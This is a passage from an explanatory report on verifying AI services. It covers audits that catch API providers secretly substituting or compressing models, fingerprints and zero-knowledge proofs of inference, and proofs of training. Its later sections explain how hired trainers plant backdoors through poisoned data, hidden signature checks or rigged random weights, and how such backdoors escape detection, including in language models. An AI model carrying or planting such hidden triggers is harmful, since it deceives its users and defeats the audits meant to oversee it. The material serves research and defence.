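Miller's argument is persuasive, and to some extent it applies to the larger companies too. Apple pays for vulnerability reports and employs outside auditors, but a million-dollar reward doesn't guarantee that researchers have found every flaw. The NEAR AI attack combined two bugs in different programs, neither of which looked disastrous to reviewers. Auditors have to find every such combination because an attacker needs only one.

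### Proving that the software cannot leak

Mathematical proof could cover cases that reviewers miss. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes two attempts to prove that software inside a TEE does not retain or leak prompts. Within a stated model of how the computer works, such a proof shows that a property holds for every possible input and sequence of steps, while testing can try only some of them.

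The first system, Verity, is a service designed for verification from the start. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. The proof establishes that an answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it is sent through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. This is hard to guarantee because a language model stores data about earlier tokens in memory. If the program reuses that memory, one patient's record could influence the answer to another clinic. This can happen without a memory error, because the program is allowed to read that memory.

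Bastion works with an existing program, llama2.c, without changing it. It proves that the compiled version can't create, modify or delete files and can write only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights that fit the structure of Llama 2 7B. It establishes less than Verity's proof because it doesn't show that the answers are correct, but developers wouldn't have to rewrite their software to use the method.

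Both systems differ greatly from what providers run. llama2.c is a deliberately simple program of several hundred lines, while SGLang is a large, fast-changing one that coordinates many GPUs for many users. Extending the proofs to SGLang would take much more work, and each update could require new proofs. A proof that covered all of NEAR AI's serving software could have exposed the flaw before the attacker found it. Such a proof would not have helped Phala's customers, because the provider had left its server in a mode that bypassed the protection.

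## Checking that the promised model was run

A company that sells access to a large model can cut its costs by running a smaller one or by quantizing the advertised one, which compresses it by rounding its weights to a coarser scale. Quantizing a model with 70 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to 35, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte processor instead of two. The answers usually stay good, so customers rarely notice. Attestation can show which weights a server loaded, but most services don't run on protected hardware, so their customers need other evidence.

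### How often services deviate

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared the output of 31 Llama endpoints sold by nine companies with the output of Meta's published weights. The output differed at 11 endpoints. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect it.

Three audits covered other parts of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested open models on OpenRouter.

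| Audit | Tested | Test | Deviated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints | Comparison of text samples | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three resellers | Answers to chosen questions | 11 (46%) matched another model; 3 more (12.5%) were unusually far from the official one |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 at nine gateways | Classifier trained on official answers | At four gateways, fewer than 75% of answers looked like GPT-5 (official service: 97%) |
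| Parikh | 96 endpoints | One-word answers | 4 (4%) |

The low figure in the last row comes from a more lenient test, so it doesn't mean that the market has improved. Parikh asked which known model an endpoint resembled most, not whether its output was the same as the original's. When he compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, 22 of the 96 stood out.

His audit also contains the clearest case of substitution. The answers from an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick most closely matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94 models. The endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three test messages, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts; Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the endpoint, it was no longer on OpenRouter. Of his other three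 mismatches, one looks like the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues tested their fingerprinting method on endpoints they set up themselves, where it wrongly flagged 3% of honest runs and missed 5% of substitutions. Errors at that rate can't explain 11 failures out of 24. But in four of the 11, the answers matched a newer or more expensive model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little to gain from that, so careless routing or confusion between closely related models seems more likely than fraud there.

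A fingerprint match doesn't guarantee quality either. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through each of three resellers. Fingerprinting still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one was further from the official model than usual. The cause of the lower scores is unknown.

### Why honest services differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

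The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software and the number of customers' requests the server processes in one batch. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues from a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts and never got an exact match.

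Providers also choose settings, often without documenting them. These include the temperature (how randomly the model picks each token), repetition penalties, and hidden instructions placed before the customer's prompt. Parikh cites a finding that a hidden instruction made two statistical tests wrongly reject the promised model 67% and 53% of the time.

Endpoints for the same model can differ enough to matter even when nobody is cheating. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for the open model gpt-oss-120B and found a gap of 12.5 points on a mathematics competition, mainly because of 8-bit "Turbo" versions. A company can sell such a version under a separate label as a cheaper product, but customers have reason to complain if it uses the original name.

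### Comparing samples of answers

Gao and colleagues ask the service and a trusted copy of the model to continue the same 20 to 25 passages, about ten times each, and compare the results character by character. Suppose the trusted copy returns "cat" and "car", and the service returns "dog" and "dot". The two words within each group agree in two positions. Between the groups, the only agreement is the final "t" of "cat" and "dot", which makes an average of 0.25 over the four possible pairs. The test statistic adds the agreement within each group and subtracts twice the agreement between them:

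2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

The auditor then shuffles the words into new groups. Putting "cat" with "dog" and "car" with "dot" gives a score of 0 + 0 − 2 × 1.25 = −2.5. If the real grouping scores higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ. In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of deviations such as quantization and hidden watermarks, and auditing a commercial endpoint cost less than $1.

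Cai and colleagues found that the test does much worse when a provider cheats carefully. It rarely detected quantization in smaller models. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when the provider used the compressed version for only 20% of requests. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style couldn't tell 8-bit versions from the originals. A provider may also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, so Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret.

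His own method needs no copy of the weights. The auditor asks the model questions such as "Name a smell" and compares its answers with a record of how often each of 94 models gives each answer. If one model said "petrichor" in six of eight earlier samples and another never did, a single "petrichor" is strong evidence for the first. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, and the audit of OpenRouter cost $7.20 in total. But the method picks the closest match among the recorded models, so a compressed copy of the promised model will usually still match.

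In *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the auditor runs the claimed model and scores how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. A high temperature makes all the answers more surprising, so the method first estimates the temperature and corrects for it, then counts the answers that still look unusually surprising. When a service substituted another model for 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time, but only after allowing for repetition penalties. Without that correction, it would have flagged a model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

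The method misses some of the substitutions a provider would most want to make. In one setting, it almost never detected a switch to the previous release of the same model, and 4-bit endpoints passed the check when answers were short. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also found that detection of 4-bit serving depends on the questions and the model.

The clinic in the running example gets only a label for each scan, which is much less evidence of which model was run than a page of text. If compression changed 1% of the labels, the clinic would need about 300 scans for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label. It would also have to know which label the original network gives each scan.

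### Recomputing a run from a fingerprint

The numbers inside a model's calculation are better evidence of which model was run than the final text is. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's last hidden state after every 32 tokens. To make the fingerprint, the provider keeps the 128 largest of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3.1 8B state, because rounding affects large numbers least, and finds a polynomial that passes through them.

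With two numbers instead of 128, the polynomial is a straight line. If position 1 holds 3 and position 4 holds 9, the line is 1 + 2*x*, and the provider stores the coefficients 1 and 2. The real fingerprint has 128 coefficients and a modulus, each two bytes long, for a total of 258 bytes. Storing the complete hidden states for 32 tokens would take about 262 kilobytes.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one after another. It finds the 128 largest numbers in its own hidden state, evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions and compares the results with those numbers. In the example, it would put in 1 and 4 and expect roughly 3 and 9. A different model has its largest numbers in other positions, where the polynomial gives unrelated values.

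Computers store each number as digits and an exponent, which gives its rough size. The verifier accepts the run if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the digits of the others are close. Honest runs on different processors and software differed in at most 28 exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms or misses in these tests.

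However, Ong and colleagues tested precision by comparing 32-bit with 16-bit numbers, while providers save money by using 8 or 4 bits. They say the margin for detecting 8-bit runs is small. Karvonen and colleagues use a different fingerprint, made of a few random weighted sums of the hidden state. It distinguished 4-bit runs from honest ones almost perfectly with two tokens, and took 25% to 75% less data than existing fingerprints.

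A fingerprint shows that the model's calculation matches the text, but not that the model generated the text. A provider could write an answer with a cheap model, then run the expensive one over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. This saves money because processing a finished text is much faster than generating it.

Karvonen and colleagues address this with a second method, in which the provider and the verifier use the same random seed to choose tokens. The verifier can then predict nearly every token, and in honest runs over 98% of them matched. The verifier could detect a 4-bit model within 300 tokens, and the provider had to send only the answer. The smallest changes, such as a slightly higher temperature, were harder to detect when the verifier's hardware differed from the provider's.

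### Sum-check on two weights

A cryptographic proof lets the clinic check an answer without having the weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that reveals nothing about them. It can't later find other weights that fit the same string. Each proof then concerns a public statement (*A*, *x*, *y*, Com(*W*)), which means that the network structure *A* with the committed weights *W* turns the input *x* into the output *y* (*Hollow-LLM Attack*, 2026).

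Many of these proofs use sum-check, a protocol from around 1990. Suppose a layer has the weights (2, 3) and the input (1, 5), and the server claims that the output is 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17. The server draws a line through the weights, *w*(*t*) = 2 + *t*, which gives 2 at *t* = 0 and 3 at *t* = 1. The line through the inputs is *x*(*t*) = 1 + 4*t*. The server multiplies the two lines and sends the product to the client:

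*p*(*t*) = 2 + 9*t* + 4*t*².

The client checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 2 + 15 = 17. It then picks a random value of *t*, say 6, and calculates *p*(6) = 200. This should equal *w*(6) × *x*(6) = 8 × 25, and it does.

A server that claimed 20 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 2 + 12*t* + 4*t*², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. At *t* = 6 this gives 218 instead of 200. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if the client picks *t* at random from a billion values, a false claim passes with probability at most two in a billion.

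This saves no work with two weights but a lot with a long list. The server pairs each weight in the first half of the list with one in the second half and draws a line through each pair. The client's random *t* picks one point on every line, which leaves a list half as long. After ten rounds, a list of 1,024 weights has shrunk to a single value, and the client has received only three numbers per round.

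The client is left with two values to check, 8 for the weights and 25 for the input. A layer's input is the previous layer's output, so another sum-check traces 25 back through the previous layer, and this repeats until the client reaches its own scan. The company proves that 8 follows from the committed weights. Numbers such as 8 and 200 would gradually reveal the weights, so a zero-knowledge version masks them. In practice, the company also derives each *t* by hashing its earlier messages, which gives a value it can't control, and sends everything as a single proof.

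### From SafetyNets to language models

SafetyNets, which Ghodsi, Gu and Garg presented in 2017, applied sum-check to small neural networks. It replaced ReLU with squaring, as CryptoNets had, and did not hide the weights. Proofs for more realistic networks were slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by the image classifier MobileNet.

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM proved that a run of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, was computed correctly. It uses sum-check for the matrix products. For functions such as softmax, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a lookup table of correct pairs.

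The zkLLM paper reports a proving time of under 15 minutes and a proof of less than 200 kilobytes, which takes a few seconds to check. Karvonen and colleagues correctly give 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 for the proof, which fits the reported proving time. Ong and colleagues mistakenly give 986 seconds for making the proof and 803 for checking it.

Both papers estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for one step and 18 days for the other. These estimates are probably far too high, because the company commits to its weights once, not for every token. A transformer can also process a finished text in one pass, as the TOPLOC verifier does, so one larger proof could cover many tokens. A customer who wants a proof with every reply would still wait much longer for the proof than for the text.

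Newer systems have made proofs easier to produce but haven't extended them to larger models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 compiler that converts ordinary networks automatically and takes about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model layer by layer. LLaMA-2-13B is still the largest model in the published comparisons.

Checking only some of a provider's answers can make cheating risky. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies verifiable computation to a small random sample of requests and reports that this reduces the service's throughput by less than 1%. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, checking 44 randomly chosen requests has a 99% chance of catching it. This would deter a company that cheats routinely, but it wouldn't tell the clinic whether the provider cheated on today's scan.

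### What each check requires

| Check | The verifier needs | The provider must |
|---|---|---|
| One-word questions | Answers, and earlier answers from a trusted source | Do nothing |
| Model equality test | Answers, and samples from a trusted copy | Do nothing |
| API-TAIL | Answers, the weights and a machine to run them | Do nothing |
| Shared random seed | Answers, the weights and a machine to run them | Use the agreed seed |
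| TOPLOC | Answers, the weights, a machine to run them and fingerprints | Send about 8 bytes per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer, the proof and the commitment | Compute the proof |

The company in the running example won't give the clinic its weights, which rules out the three checks that need them. The clinic could hire an auditor whom the company trusts with a copy. To check a real request, the auditor would have to read the scan, which would expose the patient's data to another party. The auditor could instead send test scans of its own, but this check would work only if the company couldn't tell them from real ones.

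### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes that the committed network labelled this scan "clear". The network may still be bad at finding tumours. Nor does the commitment say where the weights came from, and a dishonest company could commit to a cheap model from the start. Somebody therefore has to test the committed network. A regulator could do this once and publish the commitment of the version it approved, and the clinic could then check that each label came from that version. (The next section covers proofs of how a network was trained.)

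The proof also covers only the steps its designers included, which may leave out the program that resizes the scan, any hidden instructions, or the choice of each token from the model's scores. It doesn't show that the bill is correct either. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found five resellers that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests.

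A proof also does not keep the scan private. Hiding the scan as well would mean proving a calculation on encrypted numbers, which would add the computation for the proof to the already heavy computation that homomorphic encryption requires.

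## Backdoors planted by a hired trainer, and proofs of training

The checks in the previous section start from a finished set of weights and can't reveal what somebody trained into them. Suppose the clinic has thousands of labelled scans but nobody who can train a network. It sends the scans to a hired trainer, gets back weights and runs them on its own computer, so no outsider can see its later scans or swap the model. But the trainer may have planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. The trainer could then sell "clear" results to people who need them for a job or an insurance policy.

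### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this threat for outsourced training. In its threat model, the client sends the trainer a network structure and training data but holds back some labelled examples, and accepts the weights only if the network is accurate enough on those examples. The trainer can't change the structure or see the held-out examples, but it can train the network any way it likes.

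A separate trigger detector would change the network's structure, so the trainer has to fit the rule into the weights by poisoning the training data. For example, it could copy 1,000 scans that show tumours, brighten one corner pixel in each copy, label the copies "clear" and add them to the training set. Ordinary training then finds weights with which the network labels the originals "tumour" and the copies "clear".

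The held-out test misses the backdoor because the held-out scans don't contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary scan in a million, a test on 1,000 scans has at most a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, the clinic would see a single wrong label, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

Gu and colleagues first tested a small classifier for handwritten digits. The trigger was one or more bright pixels in the corner, which made the network read every digit as the next one up. They then used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker as the trigger. The sticker made the network classify stop signs as speed limits:

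| Trigger | Honest network, no trigger | Backdoored network, no trigger | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixels on digits | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |
| Yellow square on stop signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

For the digits, poisoning 10% of the training set was enough to plant the backdoor. The bomb-sticker backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by almost three percentage points, but a client who had never trained a network without a backdoor would have nothing to compare this with. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

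Many developers download a finished network and retrain it for their own task. To imitate this, Gu and colleagues took an American traffic-sign network with a backdoor that caused random wrong labels when a sign carried a sticker, and retrained its last three layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of one derived from a network without a backdoor. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other retrained network.

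The backdoor survived because the neurons that respond to the sticker were in layers that the retraining did not change. Multiplying the weights leading into these neurons by 20 reduced accuracy on images with the sticker to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 68.3%. Retraining every layer would have been a harder test.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a network can learn a trigger rule from poisoned labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Poisoning also can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule and both failed with a cryptographically hard one.

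However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the clinic is unlikely to have before an attack. The proof also covers only rules that enter through the labels, but a hired trainer can write the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training.

### A signature check inside the classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoors that a hired trainer can plant and proves that no efficient test can find them. One of the constructions hides a digital signature check in the classifier.

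The toy signatures from the discussion of Apple's servers illustrate how the backdoor works. The public numbers are 33 and 3, and the trainer's secret number is 7. Suppose the main part of a scan, together with the answer the trainer wants, gives the number 5. The trainer uses the secret number to compute the signature 14 and writes it into the last digits of a few pixels, where nobody would notice. The network cubes 14, divides by 33, gets a remainder of 5, and returns the trainer's answer. If the signature doesn't match, the network behaves normally.

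If *h* is the original classifier, *w* the main part of the scan, *y* the trainer's chosen answer and *σ* the signature, the new classifier is

*h*′(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *y* if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

The two classifiers can differ only on inputs with a valid signature. If an auditor could efficiently find such an input by querying the network, the auditor could also efficiently forge a signature, meaning produce a valid one without the secret number. An auditor could forge a toy signature by trying all 33 possibilities, but real schemes use far larger numbers, and cryptographers know no efficient way to forge their signatures. For the same reason, an accuracy test can't distinguish the two classifiers.

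Each signature is valid for only one message, so seeing a triggered scan doesn't help an outsider make another, whereas anyone who learned about the sticker in *BadNets* could use it on any sign.

This construction works with any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from auditors who can't examine the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from those who can. The construction also needs extra neurons, which a client who prescribed the exact structure might notice. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a working version for image classification and acknowledges that the check adds considerable computation.

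Retraining probably won't remove the check. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change would affect the network's error. On ordinary scans the check always fails, and small changes to its weights usually don't alter that. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to protect a whole network from gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any one weight can affect only one vote, which isn't enough to change the result, so gradient descent leaves all the weights as they were. A client would probably become suspicious if retraining had no effect, but with the signature check alone, the rest of the network still learns normally.

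### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that remains hidden from an auditor who has all the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. Each first-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs *x* using random weights *g*, adds a random number *b*, and outputs cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)).

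The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data but cheats when generating *g*. It chooses a secret key *k* and picks each *g* so that *g*·*k* is very close to halfway between two whole numbers. Adding *k* to the input then shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign.

Take the key *k* = (1, 2), the input *x* = (0.2, 0.4) and two neurons with *b* = 0:

| *g* | *g*·*k* | *g*·*x* | Output for *x* | Output for *x* + *k* |
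|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| (−0.7, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

If the last layer adds the two outputs, the total changes from 0.50 to −0.50 and the label flips. The toy key is larger than the input, but the key in the real construction changes only a small fraction of a long input.

An auditor who knew *k* would see the random weights form thin, evenly spaced layers along *k*. In other directions they look like ordinary random numbers, and a network with thousands of inputs has far too many directions to search. Finding the layers is the continuous learning with errors problem, a relative of the problem behind homomorphic encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve certain problems about arbitrary lattices. If they are right, no efficient inspection can distinguish the backdoored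 network from an honest one. According to CIRG, Anthropic's quantum algorithm works only on structured lattices, so it doesn't undermine this assumption.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. Their network had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features. In the best version, the real key flipped 99.9% of labels, a random key flipped 50%, and none of six statistical tests detected a difference from an honest network. These results show that the trigger works and is easy to build. They are weak evidence that nobody could find the backdoor, because Collins and colleagues used at most 128 inputs and don't claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size. They also note that the same offset in many logged inputs could expose an attacker.

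According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently fool the backdoored network even more effectively than the key allows, so the trainer can hide the key but gains no special power from it.

### Which networks can hide a backdoor

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that does give the trainer an advantage. It works in deep networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer generates the first layer so that adding a secret list of whole numbers to any input barely changes the output. The trainer can therefore produce two quite different images for which the network gives nearly the same output. Such pairs also exist for honestly built networks of this kind, but under standard cryptographic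 assumptions nobody can find them efficiently.

Even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell the honest and backdoored networks apart here, because they have almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer reduces *n* inputs to *m* numbers, the auditor's advantage over guessing is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring slowly growing factors. For example, the advantage would be about 1% if the layer reduced a million pixels to 100 numbers.

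Other researchers have tried to cover networks used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends a 2022 construction to pre-trained image classifiers. It relies on sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many random-looking numbers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence as empirical.

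| Backdoor | Networks it covers | Who can't detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Auditors who can only send queries |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | Auditors with the weights and data |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Auditors with the weights and data |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Auditors with the weights and unlimited computing power |
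| Program obfuscation (2024) | Any network, including language models | Auditors with the weights, but the method is impractical |

The clinic's classifier would probably have many trained layers, so the strongest practical results don't apply to it. That doesn't make it safe, because nobody has a test that reliably finds every backdoor in such a network, and networks poisoned with the simple method in *BadNets* already pass the test most clients would run.

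### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client might be able to neutralise a backdoor it can't detect. One method from the 2022 paper runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. It works only if the noise is much larger than the trigger, the change to the input that activates the backdoor. A trainer who knows how much noise the client adds can design a trigger that survives it.

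*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) removes a backdoor's effect without first detecting the backdoor, which the paper compares to washing one's hands to remove unseen germs. Suppose the correct answers follow the rule 2*x* + 1, and the network is right almost everywhere but has a backdoor that makes it return 100 for *x* = 3. To get the answer for 3, the client queries the network at two random values instead, say 10 and 20, and gets 21 and 41. The straight line through these points gives 7 at *x* = 3, which is correct. The client repeats this with other random values and takes the median of the results.

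The trainer can corrupt the network's answers on a few chosen inputs, but corrupting them on most random inputs would make the network fail an accuracy test. The method therefore works even if the trainer is dishonest, provided that the correct answers nearly follow a linear rule. The 2024 paper has similar methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

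There is no reason to think that tumours in chest scans follow such simple rules. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. With *n* inputs, the network's ordinary answers must be up to 20*n* times as accurate as the answer the client wants, or up to 20 million times for a million-pixel scan. An improved version magnifies errors less, but the clinic can't yet use any of these methods to clean its network.

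### Checkpoints from the training run

The client can instead ask for evidence of how the trainer produced the weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes a log in which the trainer records, at regular intervals, the current weights and which training examples it used. The trainer signs and timestamps the log so that nobody else can claim it. To check the log, a verifier repeats the training from one set of recorded weights to the next and compares the result with the recorded weights.

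*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the rule for a valid log as

*d*(*θ*ᵢ₊₁, *g*(*θ*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ *ε*,

where *θ*ᵢ is one set of weights, *x*ᵢ is the data for the next update, *g* performs the update and *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights. In the SecureML example, one step changed the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6875, 0.875). If the log has (0.6874, 0.8751), the distance is about 0.00014, so the entry passes with a tolerance *ε* of 0.001.

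The tolerance is necessary because different processors round differently, but a dishonest trainer can exploit it. Deviations of 0.001 in the same direction in each of 10,000 recorded intervals could add up to 10 if later training didn't undo them. Repeating every interval would take as much work as the original training, so verifiers usually check only the largest updates. A trainer who knows this can spread its changes over many small updates.

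Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training, because running gradient descent backwards is difficult. They supported this with experiments but did not prove it, and other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) revisits the argument and presents attacks that work against more versions of the check.

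### Repeating the training exactly

A verifier wouldn't need a tolerance if it could reproduce the trainer's weights exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh developed a way to do this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the results, which removes most differences between processors. Borderline values can still round differently, as when one processor gets 0.2499 and another gets 0.2501, which round to 0.2 and 0.3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

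If the final weights differ, the two parties find the first step where they disagree by comparing their intermediate weights at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. For 10,000 steps this takes at most 14 comparisons, and a referee then needs to repeat only the disputed step.

Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on different Nvidia processors. The auditor has to repeat the whole run, so checking roughly doubles the computation. The clinic must also trust the auditor with its scans.

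### Proving the training

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the client check a training run without repeating it or seeing the data. The trainer commits to the data and the starting weights, then proves that each step followed the agreed procedure. Proving training takes more computation than proving inference, because each training step also includes the backward pass and the weight update.

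zkDL (IACR, 2023) proves single training steps. Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), extends one short proof after every step until it covers the whole run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by training only an adapter, a small set of weights added to an otherwise unchanged language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model scores on text chosen by an auditor, but not how the trainer produced the model.

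| System | What it proves | Network | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, first version | Each training step | 200 million weights | Under 1 minute per step |
| Kaizen | All steps so far | 10 million weights | At least 15 minutes per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each step of adapter training | Language model with an adapter | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the operations covered |

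A laptop can verify the 4.1-megabyte final proof for an adapter in 0.18 seconds. The obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. At these speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days for the smaller adapter, up to a week with zkDL and more than 100 days with Kaizen.

zkLLMPoT handles much larger models because its cost doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But it is in effect a held-out test with hidden weights. A network like those in *BadNets* would pass it honestly, because the auditor's text wouldn't contain the trigger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups it with other proofs of a single property, such as proofs that the trainer added the noise required for differential privacy.

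### Data, code and randomness

A proof of every training step rules out a backdoor only if the client has fixed everything that went into the training. The client must fix the code, including the network structure, the learning rate and the number of steps. Otherwise the trainer could prove that it correctly ran a program containing a signature check. The client must also fix the starting weights, because if the trainer begins with a downloaded model, a proof of the later fine-tuning doesn't cover a backdoor already in that model.

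The client must also ensure that the random numbers used in training are generated properly. In the random-features backdoor, the trainer runs the right program on the right data, so a proof of those two things would be valid despite the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it generated them properly, or that several servers generate them together. In a simple two-party version, the client and trainer each commit to a number, then reveal it, and add the two modulo a large number. The result is random if either of them chose randomly.

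Committing to a dataset fixes which data the trainer uses but doesn't ensure that the data is clean. Suppose the trainer collects the scans itself and adds a bright pixel and a false "clear" label to 10% of them. It then commits to this dataset and trains exactly as agreed. The proof is valid, but the network has a backdoor. The same happens if an outsider poisons the data before an honest trainer commits to it.

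The clinic can prevent the trainer from adding poisoned scans by publishing a commitment to its own approved records and requiring a proof that the trainer used only those. It still has to check the records and their labels. This works if the clinic is only renting computing power. If it is paying for expertise, the trainer may choose the data, the code and the starting model, so the clinic has no agreed procedure to check the training run against. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it open.

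## What answers and network traffic still reveal

Even if the company's neural network is sound and the protocol protecting it works perfectly, the clinic still receives answers, and outsiders can still see encrypted messages pass between the two. The simulation definition covers neither the agreed output nor the size of the messages. Answers can reveal weights or training data, and message lengths can reveal what a customer is asking about.

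### Recovering weights from scores

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers. In the simplest case, the attacker only has to solve equations, as Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020) explain in *Privacy in Deep Learning*. A one-layer model that scores patients on ten measurements has eleven unknown constants, so an attacker can calculate them all from the exact scores for eleven well-chosen queries. Researchers later extended exact extraction to small ReLU networks, but not to anything like a commercial language model.

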